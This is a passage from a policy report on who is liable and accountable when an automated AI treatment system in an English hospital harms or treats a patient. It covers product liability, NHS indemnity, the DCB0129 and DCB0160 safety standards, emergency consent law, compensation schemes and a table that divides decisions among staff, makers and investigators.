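Claims against the software's developer are harder. Lawton and colleagues explain that software sold without hardware appears not to be a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Courts also judge whether a product was defective when the maker supplied it, so a harmful later update may not count as a defect. The Law Commission is reviewing these rules. The new EU directive should apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December, according to Medical Protection, so the same software could lead to different claims in Belfast and Liverpool.

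NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, expects patients to sue the treating organization far more often than the developer. In guidance announced in September, it confirmed that its indemnity schemes cover care involving AI, even when staff use a tool outside the approved process. The schemes don't cover legal defense against criminal charges for gross negligence. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was in use and to require suppliers to carry enough insurance to repay the NHS after a claim.

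#### The clinical safety standards

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 is for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 is for the organizations that use it. DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to manage and document clinical risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess the risks again in its own setting. For instance, a manufacturer might have tested the ward software with one pump, while only the hospital would know that its night staff keep a different one on standby.

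Health bodies currently have to "have regard to" the digital clinical safety standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply with them. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to be binding, including on IT suppliers. All 11 of NHS England's focus groups found critical gaps in the standards, including in the governance of AI. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* included a public consultation on revising them, which closed on 11 September.

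The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) has published its advice to the government, which has yet to respond. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission recommended that contracts state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls. That should help, but a contract between two organizations doesn't establish what a nurse may switch off during a night shift.

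### Consent in an emergency

Treating someone without consent is normally unlawful, even if it helps them, but there is an exception for emergencies. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court held that a doctor may treat a patient who is unconscious or otherwise can't consent, if the harm from not treating is imminent and greater than the harm the treatment threatens. The doctor should still try to reach a relative if there is time. In England, section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a person who takes reasonable steps to check whether the patient can decide, and who reasonably believes that the patient can't and that the treatment is in the patient's best interests.

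These rules are hard to apply to a machine because they depend on what a person checked and believed at the time. The hypothetical system measured heart rate and blood pressure, neither of which shows whether a patient can answer a question. Someone with a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg may still be able to refuse treatment. A court could instead consider the beliefs of the doctor who set the limits, but the doctor formed those beliefs hours before the emergency.

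The exception also ends when the patient can decide again. In the recovery version, the patient may have been able to decide before the nurses arrived. A doctor at the bedside would have explained the pacing, which hurts, and asked whether to continue, but the system had no step for this.

Relying on the exception is hardest to justify when staff had time to ask beforehand, as they did that evening. To make the question useful, staff would name both treatments, explain that a machine might start them before anyone arrived, and say when the permission expired. A line in the hospital's general admission form wouldn't cover all this. If the patient couldn't decide even then, a doctor could have made a best-interests decision in advance and recorded the reasons.

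### Comparing the remedies

Naming an accountable officer would make one person answerable for the system, though it would not compensate anyone who is harmed. The officer should be a senior executive with the power to refuse a connection and to switch the system off. A clinical safety officer who can only write a warning isn't enough. The executive also needs the test results, the logs and a budget for fixing faults. Otherwise, the hospital could simply be giving a more senior person the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

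Manufacturers could instead accept liability for whatever their devices do within approved limits. Medical Protection wants the UK to apply strict liability to AI systems, so patients wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It helps doctors defend claims, so it has an interest in this change, but its main argument, that the party controlling the design can make it safer, is sound. The manufacturer would pay if a norepinephrine controller harmed a patient with a dose within its limits, unless the hospital had raised the limit or connected an untested pump, in which case the hospital would pay. This division works well for a simple controller. But an AI agent allowed to choose among hundreds of treatments would almost always be within its limits, so its manufacturer would carry nearly all the risk and might refuse to sell it.

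No-fault compensation pays injured patients without a finding that anyone did wrong. New Zealand has such a scheme for injuries caused by treatment, including those from equipment failures, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. Lawton and colleagues describe a narrower proposal by Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and software companies would share the risk through an insurance pool. If hospitals used a system 5,000 times a year, it injured 1 patient in 1,000, and each injury cost $1 million, the five injuries would cost $5 million, or $1,000 per use.

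Patients claiming from a compensation fund would still have to show that the machine caused the injury, which is difficult when they were already close to death. A flat charge on manufacturers would give careless ones no reason to improve, so the charge should rise with the number of injuries their machines cause. The EU directive allows a more limited fund, preferably financed without public money, for cases where no one is liable or the liable party cannot pay.

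Independent investigation gives patients and staff an explanation but no compensation. A nurse who fears for her job may tell more to investigators who don't assign blame than to her employer. But these investigators can examine only a few cases. DHSC's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* reports about 3,000 NHS safety investigations a year, out of some 600 million contacts with patients. Investigators would rarely examine an unexplained recovery unless a rule required it.

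The remedies would probably work best together. The hospital would pay the patient first, then recover the money from the manufacturer if the logs showed a defect. A 2018 British law set up a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which the car's insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The accountable officer would answer for the system, and outside investigators would examine every death and every treatment that nobody had authorized.

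### Who decides what

A hospital could divide the decisions as follows, with a name and a deputy for each role on every shift.

| Stage | Who | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before connection | Model developer | Which uses to support, which to forbid, and when to warn customers about a change |
| | Device maker | Which commands the pump and pacing unit will accept, and the limits that no software can exceed |
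| | Clinical safety officer | Whether the evidence covers this ward, its equipment and its night staffing |
| | Accountable executive | Whether to connect the system at all, and who may switch it off |
| | Treating doctor, with the patient | Which treatments may start automatically, within what limits and until when |
| During the event | Bedside nurse | Whether the patient needs help at once, and whether to stop the machine |
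| | Doctor on call | Whether to continue, change or end each treatment |
| | Patient, once able | Whether to accept further treatment |
| After the event | Nurse in charge | Whether other patients are safe, and who will preserve the devices and logs |
| | Accountable executive | Whether to suspend automatic treatment, what to report and what to tell the patient or family |
| | Device maker and model developer | Whether other hospitals need a warning, a fix or a recall |
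| | Independent investigator | What happened and what should change, whether the patient lived or died |
| | Hospital's insurer or indemnity scheme | How much to pay the patient or family, and whether to recover it from the maker |
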